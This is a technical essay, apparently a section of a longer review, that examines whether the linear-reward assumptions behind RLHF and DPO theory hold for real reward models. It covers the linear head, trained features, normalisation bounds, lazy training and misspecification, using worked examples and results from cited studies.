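The bounds of Zhu and colleagues require a feature map φ that the learner knows in advance and a true reward of the form θ* · φ. Nobody writes down φ for a deep reward model, but the model ends in a linear layer, and theorists usually cite that layer to defend the linearity assumption. For instance, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) assumes a linear true reward and calls this "partially justified" because many modern reward models are linear layers on top of language models.

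Written out in full, the defence has four premises, one for each assumption that "the reward is linear" usually contains:

1. Linear head: a deployed reward model computes its score by multiplying its last hidden vector by a weight vector.
2. Fixed features: reward training leaves the network below the head unchanged, so the hidden vector is a known function of the text.
3. Linear preference: the reward behind people's choices is a weighted sum of the entries of that vector.
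4. Bounded features: the vector and the weights have limited length.

Standard reward models have a linear last layer. It is harder to also have features that are fixed in advance and in which human preference is linear. If a developer freezes the network, the features are fixed, but they come from a model trained to predict text, and human preference may not be linear in them. If the developer trains the network on preferences, the last-layer features can adapt until preference is roughly linear in them, but then nobody knows the features in advance.

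### What follows from a linear head

A few reward models depart from the standard design. ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. For any one prompt, the combined score is still linear in the last hidden vector, but the weight vector changes with the prompt.

Even when a reward model has a single linear head, this only makes the learned reward linear in the last-layer features, while the theorems assume that the true reward is linear. A network trained on preference labels chosen by coin flip would also produce scores of the form θ · φ(x, y), so we can't infer anything about human preference from that form.

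The linear head does make the score easy to split into parts. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the head multiplies the total after the last block by its weight vector, so the score is a sum of one term per block. This split is exact except for a final normalisation step. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for inspecting reward models that is based on this split. In both ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, another open model with 8 billion parameters, the last feed-forward block had one of the ten largest terms in at least 192 of every 200 preference pairs.

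Nadaf then tested whether the blocks with large terms are also causally important. For each of the 64 blocks, Nadaf replaced the block's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and recorded the change in score. The rank correlation between the terms and the changes averaged −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, the largest term was 5.6, from the last feed-forward block, while the largest change was 30.3, from the first.

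These averages come from three preference pairs per model, so the exact values mean little. The large effect of the first block isn't surprising, since every later block works from its output. Nadaf attributes the near-zero effects of late blocks to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the change. This explanation can't be right for the last block, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. The mismatch there probably comes from how the terms treat the normalisation, or from contributions that both responses share.

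The score in Skywork-Reward is still exactly linear in the last vector, but not in anything that comes before it, including the text.

### Features that move during training

Zhu and colleagues assume in their footnote on InstructGPT that "one only fine-tunes the last layer". Their theorems therefore describe training only the last layer, which is a different procedure from full fine-tuning.

Training only the head, with the backbone frozen, keeps the convex loss of the linear model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that reward models trained this way have performed competitively.

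Privacy is another reason to train few parameters. A training procedure is *differentially private* if adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of its output. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy only to reward learning, then use the private reward model to re-rank responses from the reference policy, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The usual way to train privately is to add noise to every coordinate of every gradient, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. The noise vector for a full network of 8 billion parameters is about 1,400 times as long as for a head with 4,096 weights.

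Full fine-tuning changes the features a great deal. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons labelled by ArmoRM instead of humans. The head's weight vector started with a length of about 1 and ended within about 2% of that. But the distance between the hidden vectors of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training in both models for which they plotted it.

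The gradients explain the pattern. Write u for the head's weights, h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected responses, and Δr for the difference between their scores. Then a gradient step moves

$$u \text{ along } \sigma(-\Delta r)\,(h^+-h^-), \qquad h^+ \text{ along } \sigma(-\Delta r)\,u, \qquad h^- \text{ along } -\sigma(-\Delta r)\,u .$$

The loss pushes the hidden vectors of good responses along u and those of bad responses against it, though the backbone can't move them freely. The head itself changes little early or late in training. At the start, the model gives both responses similar rewards, so σ(−Δr) is near one half, but the two hidden vectors are close together and the head gets only a small push. Later the vectors are far apart, but the model usually ranks the responses correctly, so σ(−Δr) is small. Since u starts out random, much of the learning seems to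 consist of aligning the features with an arbitrary direction. The head's constant length doesn't quite prove this, because a vector can turn by 8 degrees while growing by only 1%.

The proof of the error bound fails when training changes the features. The proof treats the feature differences z_i as given and the labels as independent noise, but after full fine-tuning z_i also depends on the labels. Suppose each response appears in only one comparison and the backbone is large enough to memorise the data. The backbone could learn a single feature that is 1 for every winner and 0 for every loser. The head would then fit 100,000 comparisons perfectly with d = 1, and √(d/n) would be 0.003, although the model had learned nothing about new responses.

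The coverage matrix has the same problem. If it is computed from features trained on the comparisons, it leaves out the uncertainty about those features. The pessimistic penalty can then be small for responses that the reward model scores quite wrongly.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use a method between these two procedures in *Reviving The Classics*. They freeze the language model, take its embedding of each prompt and response, and train a small network with three hidden layers on top. To decide which pairs to label next, they treat the small network's last layer as a linear model with known features. The *Fisher information* measures how much information a set of comparisons provides about that layer's weights. It is the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the comparisons, whereas the curvature of the loss in the proof of the error bound is the average. They look for the batch that gives this matrix the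 largest determinant, obtain the labels, retrain the whole small network and repeat.

This matrix differs from Σ by the factor p(1 − p). A pair in which one response is preferred with probability 0.98 needs a feature difference about 3.6 times as long as that of an evenly matched pair to contribute the same amount of information.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, using embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the labels. In each round, each rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The Fisher rule and a variant that also counts earlier rounds performed best and were the most stable across five random seeds. They beat a rule that used only the feature differences, which is closer to the design of Scheid and colleagues.

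The features are fixed within each round but change between rounds, so linear theory guides the choice of each batch but does not provide a guarantee for the whole procedure. Shen and colleagues call using last-layer features a heuristic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, introduces the method through linear Bradley-Terry models on the embedding space, the simplified case from which Shen and colleagues start.

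### A frozen-feature analysis that survives full training

Razin and colleagues show that conclusions drawn by assuming fixed features can still hold when training changes the features. They compare the usual reward model, which they call explicit, with an *implicit* one from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model π on comparisons without a reward head and uses β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward. Both kinds can start from the same network and use the same data and loss, but earlier experiments had found that explicit models usually rank unseen responses better.

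With frozen features, one training step on a comparison changes the explicit reward of any other response, with hidden vector h, by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta r)\; h\cdot(h^+-h^-),$$

where η is the step size. A response gains reward if its hidden vector is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, whatever words it contains. For the implicit reward, the same calculation includes extra factors that depend on the particular tokens in each response. A paraphrase of the chosen response can then lose reward because it says the same thing in different words.

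In a simplified case where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it has not seen. They also prove that the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the *max-margin separator* does, where this separator is the weight vector that separates the training pairs by the widest margin. Which pairs this guarantee covers therefore depends on the hidden vectors.

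Their experiments trained all the parameters. In a small test with four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, explicit models ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while implicit models ranked about 2% of them correctly. The larger tests used six language models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three random seeds.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
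|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models outperform the implicit ones when the wording changes but the meaning stays similar, as the analysis predicts. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the backbone adds further terms, which depend on the architecture, but they take the match with their experiments as a sign that these terms do not cancel the effect. They also reject a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. On a task that involved finding closed routes through a graph, an implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time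 without ever generating one.

This is fairly good evidence that a qualitative prediction can hold even when the fixed-features premise fails. It doesn't justify the error rates, which depend on the features being independent of the labels. The analysis also doesn't explain why the implicit models lead by ten points on maths and code after training on chat. A linear head trained on maths does no better than chance on chat and code, so the hidden vectors it uses are far from a universal set of features for preference.

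### From readable concepts to additive preferences

The main reason to expect human preference to be linear in a language model's hidden vector h is the *linear representation hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, language models represent many high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden vectors. If politeness is such a concept, there is a vector v for which v · h is larger when the text is more polite, and adding a positive multiple of v to the hidden vectors inside the network makes the model behave as if the text were more polite.

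Some experiments on reward models support this for individual concepts. In the test on agreement and disagreement, Razin and colleagues checked whether the max-margin separator computed from the original responses also ranked the paraphrases correctly. It ranked all of them correctly with instruction-tuned models and about 97% with base models.

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts by contrasting example texts and added multiples of each direction inside Skywork-Reward. The score rose almost linearly each time. In ArmoRM, the effects were about 1% as large. But the directions may not represent the concepts they are named after. In Skywork-Reward, adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 per unit and adding "hedging" raised it by 0.71, although one would expect opposite effects. The two directions probably share some component that has little to do with either concept. Also, any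 smooth function would look nearly linear over a small range.

Even if every concept that matters to people has its own clean direction, their preference need not be linear. Suppose people like a confident tone when an answer is correct and dislike it when the answer is wrong:

| True reward | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 |

Suppose also that the hidden vector contains one entry for correctness and one for confidence, each exactly 0 or 1, so both concepts can be read from it perfectly. A linear reward must give confidence the same weight in both rows, but the true value of confidence is +1 in the first row and −1 in the second. If people compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fitting linear reward gives correctness a weight of about 1.83 and confidence a weight of exactly zero. It therefore scores a wrong answer the same whether or not it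 sounds confident, and more comparisons of the same kind will not change that.

A third entry that is 1 only for answers that are both correct and confident would make the reward linear again. So linear preference requires directions for the combinations people care about as well as for the concepts. A frozen network may have some of these directions, since combinations can also help predict text, but it can't have an independent direction for every combination. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, more than the 4,096 entries of the hidden vector in LLaMA 7B.

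A backbone trained on the comparisons can learn the missing combination, so linear preference is more plausible after full fine-tuning.

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that preference is linear in the features. With 4,096 features, a linear head can perfectly fit almost any 4,096 comparisons, whatever their labels, because it has as many weights as there are comparisons. It has an even chance of perfectly fitting 8,192 comparisons with random labels. A better test would be to train a linear head and a small nonlinear network on the same frozen features, and check whether the network still ranks new responses better as the training data grows.

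Shen and colleagues conjecture that their method works because the embeddings are "already close to linear features". Their results don't test this, since the network between the embeddings and the last layer can compute features in which the reward is linear, even if it isn't linear in the embeddings. They show something similar in a two-dimensional example where the true reward has two separate peaks. A weighted sum of the two coordinates has no peaks, but a network with 16 hidden units per layer can learn the shape. Their formal setup uses separate symbols for the embedding and the last-layer features because the reward may not be linear in the embedding.

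Yu and colleagues' study of best-of-n sampling with a penalty for unfamiliar responses has a similar gap between theory and experiment. In their theory, a response is a normally distributed vector, and both the true and the learned reward are linear in it. The two rewards agree on a small subspace that contains θ*, so the learned reward is wrong only in directions that don't affect the true reward. Choosing the response with the highest learned reward tends to select large values in those directions. Under further conditions, a penalty on unfamiliar features improves the expected true reward by an amount of order √(log n).

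In the experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers to each problem. A small network learned to reproduce the reward model's hidden vectors on ordinary answers, and its prediction error on a new answer served as the penalty. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, and then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
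|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty clearly helps, but linear preference can't be the reason. The true reward in these experiments is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and a linear function of a normally distributed vector can't take just two values. The penalty alone also does nearly as well as the penalty combined with the reward model on GSM8K, and better on the two harder sets. It probably helps mostly by selecting ordinary, properly formatted answers.

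The reward model's hidden vectors are still useful for recognising such answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce a random network's output instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The experiments therefore give more support to pessimism, and to using hidden vectors to measure familiarity, than to a linear reward. Yu and colleagues say they do not intend the linear setting as a realistic model.

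### How long the feature vectors are

The bounded-features premise is true of most current networks, at least after training. Llama and Qwen models normalise the last hidden vector before the head reads it. They rescale it so that its entries have a root-mean-square of 1, then multiply each entry by a learned factor. The length of the result is at most √d times the largest factor. (The normally distributed features in the theory of Yu and colleagues have no such limit.)

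The error bound of Zhu and colleagues is very large for real models. In the plots of Hong and colleagues, the hidden vectors have lengths of about 174 to 186 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and about 91 to 93 for a Llama model of the same size. With L = 180 and a head of length B = 1, the factor 1/γ in the bound is about e^360, or 10^156. Bounding the difference between two hidden vectors directly gives a smaller factor, since the vectors have a lot in common. But if the length of that difference can be as large as 20, the factor is still about 500 million.

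Real score gaps are smaller than these limits, but not small. Nadaf measured average gaps of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs and 9.4 on safety pairs in Skywork-Reward. If the scores are read as Bradley-Terry scores, these gaps correspond to predicted preference probabilities of 99.8% and 99.99%. A class of linear rewards that includes such gaps has a 1/γ of at least 600.

Hong and colleagues argue that the length of the hidden vectors matters in practice too. They use "overoptimization" to mean that a reward model keeps improving on the kind of data it trained on while its accuracy stalls or falls on new prompts or on responses from new language models. They attribute this mainly to growing variation in the vectors' lengths, which makes the model overconfident. Overoptimization in this sense is related to the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, but it concerns the reward model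 itself.

Their remedy penalises the square of the average reward in each training batch. The penalised models agreed better with the labelling model on new prompts and new response sources. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the penalty raised accuracy on complex preference tasks by more than five percentage points. A policy trained against that model gave 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

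The paper's results are stronger than its explanation of them. The lengths in its plots vary by only a few per cent, and at a fixed angle to the head a 2% change in length changes the score by 2%. The growing distance between chosen and rejected responses must therefore come mainly from changes in direction. The penalty also can't single out extreme rewards as the paper describes, because the square of an average has the same gradient with respect to every reward in the batch. The gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each response's own reward, which would be correct for a penalty on the sum of squares. It is still quite possible that the improvement comes from limiting the scale of the rewards.

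### Networks that barely move from their starting point

A weaker defence of linear theory allows every layer to change, provided that the changes are small. Let w stand for all the parameters of the network and w₀ for their values before reward training. Near w₀,

$$r_w(x,y)\;\approx\; r_{w_0}(x,y)+\nabla_w r_{w_0}(x,y)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in w − w₀. Its feature vector is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters at the starting point w₀, which the learner can compute before seeing any comparisons. Theorists call training *lazy* if this approximation stays accurate throughout. They also call this the *kernel regime*, because what the network learns then depends on the inner products of these gradients. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named these inner products the neural tangent kernel in 2018.

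The gradient with respect to the head's weights is the last hidden vector, so training only the head is the special case in which the other parameters are fixed. In general, the hidden vector can change, as long as its change is proportional to the change in the parameters.

The linear approximation can fail when training moves the parameters far from their starting values, as a network with two parameters shows. Let the score be r = a·b·x, where b stands for the backbone and a for the head, and let both start at 1. If training moves both to 1.1, the score becomes 1.21x and the approximation gives 1.20x. If training moves both to 3, the score becomes 9x and the approximation gives only 5x, which misses half of the change.

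Lazy training would restore known, fixed features, but their dimension d would be the number of parameters. With 8 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 280. A useful bound would have to replace d with an effective dimension, the number of directions in which the gradients vary appreciably. It would also still have to assume that the true reward is linear in the features, now as the initial score plus a weighted sum of the gradient features.

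It is an open question whether reward models train in this regime, but measurements by Hong and colleagues suggest that they don't. A lazy network's gradients stay roughly the same throughout training. The gradient with respect to the head's weights is the hidden vector, and the distance between the hidden vectors for chosen and rejected responses kept growing. If that distance grows fivefold for some pair, the head's contribution to the kernel for that pair grows 25-fold. However, the head has only a few thousand of the model's billions of parameters, and the gradients for the rest could be more stable.

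The closest evidence on whole networks is about policies. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. They saved the model at intervals and fitted a straight line to each weight over time. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfectly straight line. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also changed almost linearly. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

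A straight path of the weights over time does not show that a network is linear in its parameters. The weights can move in a straight line while the output changes very nonlinearly along it. Conversely, a lazy network's weights can follow a curved path, because gradient descent corrects some errors faster than others. The result on log-probabilities comes closer to showing laziness, because if weights and outputs both change steadily over time, the output is roughly linear in the weights along the path that training took. The kernel regime requires the output to be roughly linear in every direction in which other labels could have pushed the weights.

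Wang and colleagues prove that weights follow a straight path if training is lazy, but they do not prove the converse. Their experiments give some reason to doubt that small movements cause the straight paths. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, and so did the weights in runs with a learning rate ten times as high. Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the training signal, which averages out except in a few persistent directions.

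The supervised fine-tuning result is more relevant to reward models, because supervised fine-tuning also minimises a fixed loss on a fixed dataset. Its R² values centred on about 0.4. Fitting a straight line to a pure random walk gives an average R² of about 0.44, so 0.4 is little evidence of straight movement. However, human comparisons are noisier than demonstrations, and reward training could fall somewhere in between.

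A policy's features can also change a lot during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the same prompt and response produce significantly different hidden states at different training steps. This is a problem for the theory's log-linear policies, whose features stay fixed while the weights change.

The direct test would be to train a linearised version of the reward model on the same comparisons and see whether it ranks new responses as well as the full network. If it does, the gradient features at w₀ would be a better candidate for φ than the last hidden vector.

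## What happens when the true reward is not linear in the features

A linear reward model trained on too few comparisons has *sampling error*, meaning that its weights differ from the best ones available. If no weights reproduce the true reward, even the best ones leave a gap, called the *misspecification error*. More data reduces only the sampling error. Zhu and colleagues prove their bounds assuming that the misspecification error is zero.

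### A preference that depends on the prompt

Let a = 1 if an answer is detailed and 0 if it is brief, and let b = 1 if the prompt asks for detail and 0 if it doesn't. The true reward is +1 if a = b and −1 otherwise. Suppose 70% of prompts ask for detail, and people always compare a detailed answer with a brief one.

Both answers have the same prompt, so b cancels when their rewards are subtracted. A linear model in (a, b) therefore learns only a weight on a and predicts the same preference for every prompt.

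| Prompt | Share | True gap, detailed minus brief | People who pick the detailed answer | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for detail | 70% | +2 | 88% | 65% |
| Doesn't ask | 30% | −2 | 12% | 65% |

Across all prompts, the detailed answer wins with probability 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 ≈ 0.652. The MLE converges to the weight that gives this probability, log(0.652/0.348) ≈ 0.63. Its standard error is about 0.21 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000, so sampling error soon becomes negligible.

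A greedy policy with this weight always gives the detailed answer. Its average true reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the best policy's is 1, so the suboptimality is 0.6 for any n. Pessimism doesn't help, because every comparison covers the direction of a and so its penalty shrinks to zero as n grows. A KL penalty lowers the true reward further. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the policy gives the detailed answer 65% of the time on every prompt, and its average true reward is 0.12.

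Now add the product ab as a third feature. The true reward is

$$r = 1 - 2a - 2b + 4ab,$$

which is exactly linear. The constant and the term in b cancel, and the MLE tends to the correct weights, −2 on a and 4 on ab. As in the example of the confident tone, only the features have changed, not people's preferences.

Misspecification also makes the learned weights depend on the choice of comparisons. With ab included, the weights eventually reach the same values for any mix of the two kinds of prompt. Without ab, the weight tends to zero if half the prompts ask for detail, and to about −0.99 if 20% do, in which case the policy always answers briefly. If a developer collects data where 70% of prompts ask for detail, the policy always answers in detail. Deployed where only 20% of users want detail, it gets an average reward of −0.6, a loss of 1.6.

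This is a problem for the optimal designs of Scheid and colleagues, which choose pairs by their feature differences. Every pair here has the same difference, (1, 0), so the selection criterion does not favor a balanced mix of prompts over any other.

### Direct preference optimization and its error bounds

The implicit reward of direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from solving the formula for the best penalised policy for the reward:

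$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO puts the first term into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. For a log-linear policy, this is again logistic regression, where the reference policy determines a fixed offset for each pair.

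Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared DPO with two-stage RLHF, which learns a reward first. They gave the linear reward d_R features and the log-linear policy d_P features, and assumed that both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. If the true reward is linear and the policy class can express the best penalised policy, the suboptimality is of order

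$$\text{RLHF: } D+\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } D+\Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Λ_R and Λ_P grow when the comparisons cover some feature direction poorly. D appears because both methods maximise a reward with a KL penalty, while the bound measures only the true reward. D is at most β times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the policy that is best without the penalty.

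Lowering β can make D arbitrarily small in RLHF, but in DPO it also increases the other term in the bound, which has β in the denominator. The DPO bound is smallest when β is of order √(d_P/n), and the bound is then of the same order. The remaining difference is between d_R and d_P, which Nika and colleagues expect to be close when each episode is a single response.

They also conclude that at a fixed β, RLHF does better when n is below d and DPO does better when n is far above d. Neither comparison is very informative. When n is below d, the factor √(d/n) exceeds 1, the most a policy can lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For large n, DPO's faster rate probably comes more from the analysis than from the method, since Wu and colleagues proved a 1/n rate for reward-based RLHF with the same KL penalty.

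### The extra term when the reward is not linear

To allow for misspecification, Nika and colleagues assume that some linear reward is within ε_app of the true one on every prompt and response. Their bound for RLHF then becomes

$$D+\widetilde\Theta\!\left(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right)+2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}} .$$

The factor of 2 allows for an error of ε_app on the best policy's responses and another on the learned policy's. In the detail example, the best linear reward in this sense is zero everywhere, so ε_app = 1 and the extra term is 2, which is the largest loss possible. The actual loss is 0.6.

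The bound looks reassuring when ε_app is small, but the proof has a gap. It takes the distance between the learned weights and the best linear weights from the realizable case, where the best linear reward generates the labels. Here the true reward generates them, and the MLE can tend to quite different weights. A prompt with four responses and a single feature shows how much this can matter:

| Response | Feature | Best linear reward (weight 0.5) | True reward |
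|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| y₄ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear reward is never off by more than 0.05. Suppose people compare only y₂ with y₃. Between them, the true reward falls by 0.05 while the feature rises by 0.1, so the weight tends to −0.5. With a small β, the policy picks y₁ and loses 0.5, although the bound tends to 0.1. Under Nika and colleagues' reward class, which also rules out negative rewards, the weight is zero and the policy stays at the reference, but a uniform reference still loses 0.26. A correct bound would need to multiply ε_app by a coverage factor too, because poor coverage magnifies misspecification as well as noise.

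For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace the extra term with the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π* is the best penalised policy and π_θ* is its closest log-linear approximation. They infer that lowering β as n grows can make this term shrink to zero, provided the divergence stays bounded.

In the detail example, the divergence grows without bound as β falls if the policy also has only the features a and b. When the prompt doesn't ask for detail, π* becomes almost certain to answer briefly, while the log-linear policy becomes almost certain to give detail. On those prompts the divergence grows like 2/β, so β times the divergence tends to 2. Averaged over all prompts, this product tends to 0.6, exactly what the policy loses. If the policy has the feature ab, the divergence is zero at every β and DPO finds the best policy. A policy class richer than the reward class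 therefore helps DPO in a way that tuning β cannot.

### Which method suffers from which misspecification

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate the two model classes. They give both methods unlimited comparisons to remove sampling error, and measure the true reward minus the KL penalty. Their results do not require linearity.

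| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF is at least as good | Equal if the classes match, otherwise either can be better |

The detail example can illustrate every cell. If the reward class and the policy class both include ab, both methods find the best policy. If only the policy class includes it, DPO finds the best policy, but RLHF always gives detail. If neither class includes it, both methods fit the same weight of 0.63 and lose the same amount.

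The methods differ in the remaining case, where the reward is correct but the policy can't depend on the prompt. RLHF learns the reward exactly and then maximises its average, so its choice depends on the average gap, 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. DPO uses the log odds of the average preference, which are 0.63. Both favour detail here. If the gap on prompts where detail is unwanted were −6 instead of −2, the average gap would be −0.4 and RLHF would answer briefly. The detailed answer would still win 62% of comparisons, so DPO would keep giving detail. People reject an answer almost as reliably when it is 2 points worse as when it is 6 points worse, and DPO with a restricted policy can't recover the difference.

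Shi and colleagues use an example with three responses to prove that the gaps can be strict. The true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the features of the bad response lie halfway between those of the two good ones, so any linear reward must give the bad response the average of the good responses' rewards. When people compare all pairs equally often, the best fit is a constant reward, and RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns to avoid the bad response. If the policy class has the linear restriction instead, DPO's policy stays uniform, while RLHF with the correct reward puts nearly all its probability on one of the good responses.

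When both classes are wrong, a better fit to the comparisons need not give a better policy. In one of their constructions, the reward class contains only one function, which correctly ranks one good response above the bad one but wrongly ranks the other good response below it. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy has a penalised value of about 0.73. DPO optimises over a larger class that contains this function, selects the constant reward because it fits the comparisons better, and produces a policy with a value of 0.67.

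*Online DPO*, which collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy, sometimes beats both methods when the reward and policy classes match and are both wrong. It can't make up for a restricted policy class when the reward is realizable, even with a sampling rule designed to bring its objective close to the true one. It would change nothing in the detail example, because each prompt has only one pair of responses to compare.

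Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using another model as the true reward and three random seeds. They weakened the reward model by training only its head and last block, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak or when both were. The direction of each difference agrees with the theory, but the weak reward model also learned from a limited dataset, so its errors include sampling error.

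### A sparse reward that becomes dense

Even when the reward and policy classes are both correctly specified, the policy may be harder to learn than the reward. A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the best probability for the first token depends on how the reference model is likely to continue after it and on the reward those continuations would receive.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if only k of the d weights in θ* are nonzero, the best possible squared error in the Σ norm falls from order d/n to order k log(d/k)/n. An estimator that searches every set of k features achieves this rate but takes too much computation to run at scale. The practical alternative adds an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It guarantees a squared error of order √(k log d/n),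 or k log d/n under an extra condition on Σ.

Shi and colleagues apply this to responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token is linear with k nonzero weights, and the learner already knows the weights for the second. A learner that fits a reward model can use this sparsity. DPO's target for the first token includes the forecast, which makes the target's weights dense, and no estimator can achieve squared error below order d/n once n exceeds about d².

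The proved advantage is limited because it holds for an estimator that nobody can run. For the ℓ1 penalty, the general guarantee of √(k log d/n) is larger than d/n whenever n is above d², so it does not establish an advantage in the range where DPO's lower bound applies. The extra condition on Σ would restore an advantage. Shi and colleagues also say that their theorems do not extend directly to three or more tokens.

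How much sparsity helps depends on k, and there is little evidence about how large k is. Yao and colleagues trained a linear head with an ℓ1 penalty on the frozen features of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and d = 2,048. On two preference datasets, 4.2% to 4.5% of the weights were nonzero with 800 comparisons and 7.2% to 7.5% with 3,200. If 4.5% of the weights are nonzero, k is about 92 and k log d is about a third of d, which would be a useful but not dramatic reduction.

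These percentages also probably reflect the penalty more than they reflect people. Yao and colleagues made the penalty proportional to 1/√n, so it halved when they went from 800 to 3,200 comparisons, and the number of nonzero weights rose by about 70%. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the hidden vectors would leave the set of linear rewards unchanged but could make a sparse θ* dense.

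In GPT-2 experiments, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did, and that the gap grew as they cut the data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. This result fits the theory, but it also fits Razin and colleagues' explanation that implicit rewards depend too much on particular tokens.

### A nonlinear experiment with a realizable reward

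*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) develops a method for choosing which pairs to label and who should label them. Each labeler has a reliability for each type of question, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. At each step, the method picks the pair and labeler that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. The theory assumes a linear reward with fixed features, but one simulation tests the method on a nonlinear reward.

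In the linear simulation, the context is five random numbers x₁ to x₅, the response is a number u, and the features are x₁u², x₂u, x₃u, x₄u and x₅u. In the nonlinear version, the first feature becomes x₁u² + θ₂x₁x₂u, so it depends on θ₂, one of the weights being learned. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true weights after 1,000 labels.

| What the method chooses | Linear reward | Nonlinear reward |
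|---|---|---|
| Pairs and labelers | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| Labelers only | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| Pairs only, by a design that ignores p(1 − p) | 1.84 | 0.86 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 3.30 | 1.57 |

The full method is the most accurate in both columns, and its policy has the smallest suboptimality. But this doesn't test misspecification, because the learner knows the formula for the reward and only has to find its five weights. The true reward also becomes linear once x₁x₂u is added as a feature with weight θ₁θ₂, which is the same fix as adding ab in the detail example. The nonlinear problem even seems easier than the linear one, since every method's error is about half as large.

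To test misspecification, one would generate labels from this reward and fit a model using only the original five features. Even then the misspecification would be mild, because x₁ varies only between 1 and 2, so a multiple of x₂u can account for most of the missing term.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured the misspecification error of a linear head on real human preferences. Researchers usually report accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. Accuracy doesn't separate misspecification from sampling error or label noise.

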